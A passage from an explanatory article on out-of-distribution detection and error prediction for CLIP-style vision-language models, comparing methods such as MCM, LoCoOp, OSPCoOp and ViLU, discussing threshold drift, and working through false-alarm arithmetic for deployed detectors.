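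Their own method, OSPCoOp, uses such filled-in backgrounds as OOD examples during training. With 16 images per class, its FPR95 on the standard test was 25.1%, compared with 28.4% for LoCoOp. The gap was much larger on the dogs and wolves of ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, where OSPCoOp had an FPR95 of 5.4% and LoCoOp 28.2%. However, MCM reached 5.0% there without any training, so LoCoOp's training had made detection worse, and OSPCoOp mainly avoided this.

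Labelled images were more useful for aerial photographs, which have no clear foreground. GL-MCM's average FPR95 on these photographs was 64.6%, compared with 29.3% for LoCoOp and 24.1% for OSPCoOp.

### Drift over time

A threshold can become outdated even if the model and the class list stay the same. Suppose the scores of images from known classes follow a bell curve and the threshold rejects the lowest 5%. If a new camera lowers all these scores by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%.

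Outside words can also become outdated. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* describes how fixed words stop fitting the images when visual features drift, and proposes updating both the text and the image references during use. Ye and colleagues update their text vectors for a similar reason, and tested their method on streams made from benchmark collections. These streams differ from the slow changes that a new product range or an ageing camera would bring over several years.

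Updating a detector carries a risk that a fixed detector avoids. If a hospital starts using ultra-wide-field cameras, PROTON's prototypes will gradually move towards the new images, and PROTON will stop flagging them. This is desirable if the diagnoses are still correct, but otherwise it is dangerous. The detector doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy, so someone has to check the diagnoses for a sample of recent images. They can use the same sample to reset the threshold. The threshold also has to be reset whenever the prompts change, because Lee and colleagues found that the detectors are sensitive to wording.

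### Why an OOD score does not predict errors

MCM can be excellent at rejecting images of things that aren't on the list of class names, but poor at detecting when the model has chosen the wrong name from the list. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues give an example in *ViLU* where CLIP labels an Eskimo dog a Siberian husky with a high MCM score. The table lists their results for such errors beside Ming and colleagues' results for OOD images.

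| Class list | OOD images accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 0.1% | 73.4% |
| Oxford-Pet | 1.7% | 59.9% |
| Food-101 | 1.9% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7% | 71.3% |

*FPR95 for MCM. In the last column, the threshold accepts 95% of the correct answers.*

The columns use slightly different versions of CLIP and different temperatures, but these differences can hardly account for a 73-point gap. A forest is easy to distinguish from every car on the list, but a car of the wrong model year fits one of the names well.

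ViLU learns to predict CLIP's errors directly. It combines the image vector, the vector of the name CLIP chose, and a mixture of the vectors of all the names on the list, weighted by their relevance to the image. A small network uses these to estimate the probability that CLIP's answer is wrong. The network is trained on labelled images, some of which CLIP classified correctly and some incorrectly.

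| Method | Average of 13 datasets | ImageNet-1k | 12 datasets after training on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 70.6% | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Uncertain weights (Baumann and colleagues) | 65.1% | 70.3% | – |
| Loss prediction from the image | 57.4% | 77.0% | 89.1% |
| ViLU | 29.9% | 47.4% | 68.6% |

*FPR95 for wrong answers; lower is better.*

ViLU is far better than MCM when it can train on labelled images from the same dataset. It loses nearly all of this advantage when it trains only on a large collection of captioned images (last column). Lafon and colleagues write that ViLU beats MCM on all 12 datasets in this setting, but their results show it doing worse on four, including Stanford Cars, where it accepted 84.1% of the wrong answers. An error predictor therefore needs examples from the task it will monitor.

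Other methods compare images with other images. TrustVLM checks whether a photograph resembles stored examples of the predicted class, and intra-class probabilistic embeddings describe how much the features of each class normally vary. Both can detect an image that matches the class name but looks unlike other members of the class.

An error predictor is not necessarily a good OOD detector. ViLU's training images all belong to one of the listed classes, so its training never requires it to detect images that belong to none of them.

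### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose an app receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 35%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, the detector misses 35 of the 100 OOD images and catches 65. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 known images, causing 495 false alarms. Only 65 of the 560 alarms, or 11.6%, are true. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes almost 19 hours.

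The other rows show what happens when one thing changes.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 65 | 495 | 11.6% |
| FPR95 of 5% | 95 | 495 | 16.1% |
| 10% of the images are OOD | 650 | 450 | 59.1% |
| Known scores drift as in the camera example | 65 | 1,247 | 5.0% |
| FPR95 of 94.6%, as for MCM on ultra-wide-field images | 5 | 495 | 1.0% |

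A much better detector hardly changes the share of true alarms, because the threshold fixes the number of false ones at 495. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD images, only 16.8% of alarms would be true. To reduce false alarms, the developer has to accept more of the known images. If accepting 99% of them meant catching only 40 of the OOD images, there would be 99 false alarms, and 29% of all alarms would be true. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the missed images do, and missing 60 wolves in a breed app does less harm than missing 60 patients with an unlisted disease in a clinic.

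In the original example, the detector accepts 9,405 known images and 35 OOD ones, so the OOD share falls from 1% to 0.4%. But if the classifier mislabels 10% of the known images, and these errors are unrelated to the detector's score, about 940 of the accepted known images are mislabeled. That is about 27 times the number of missed OOD images, and a better OOD detector would do little to reduce these errors.
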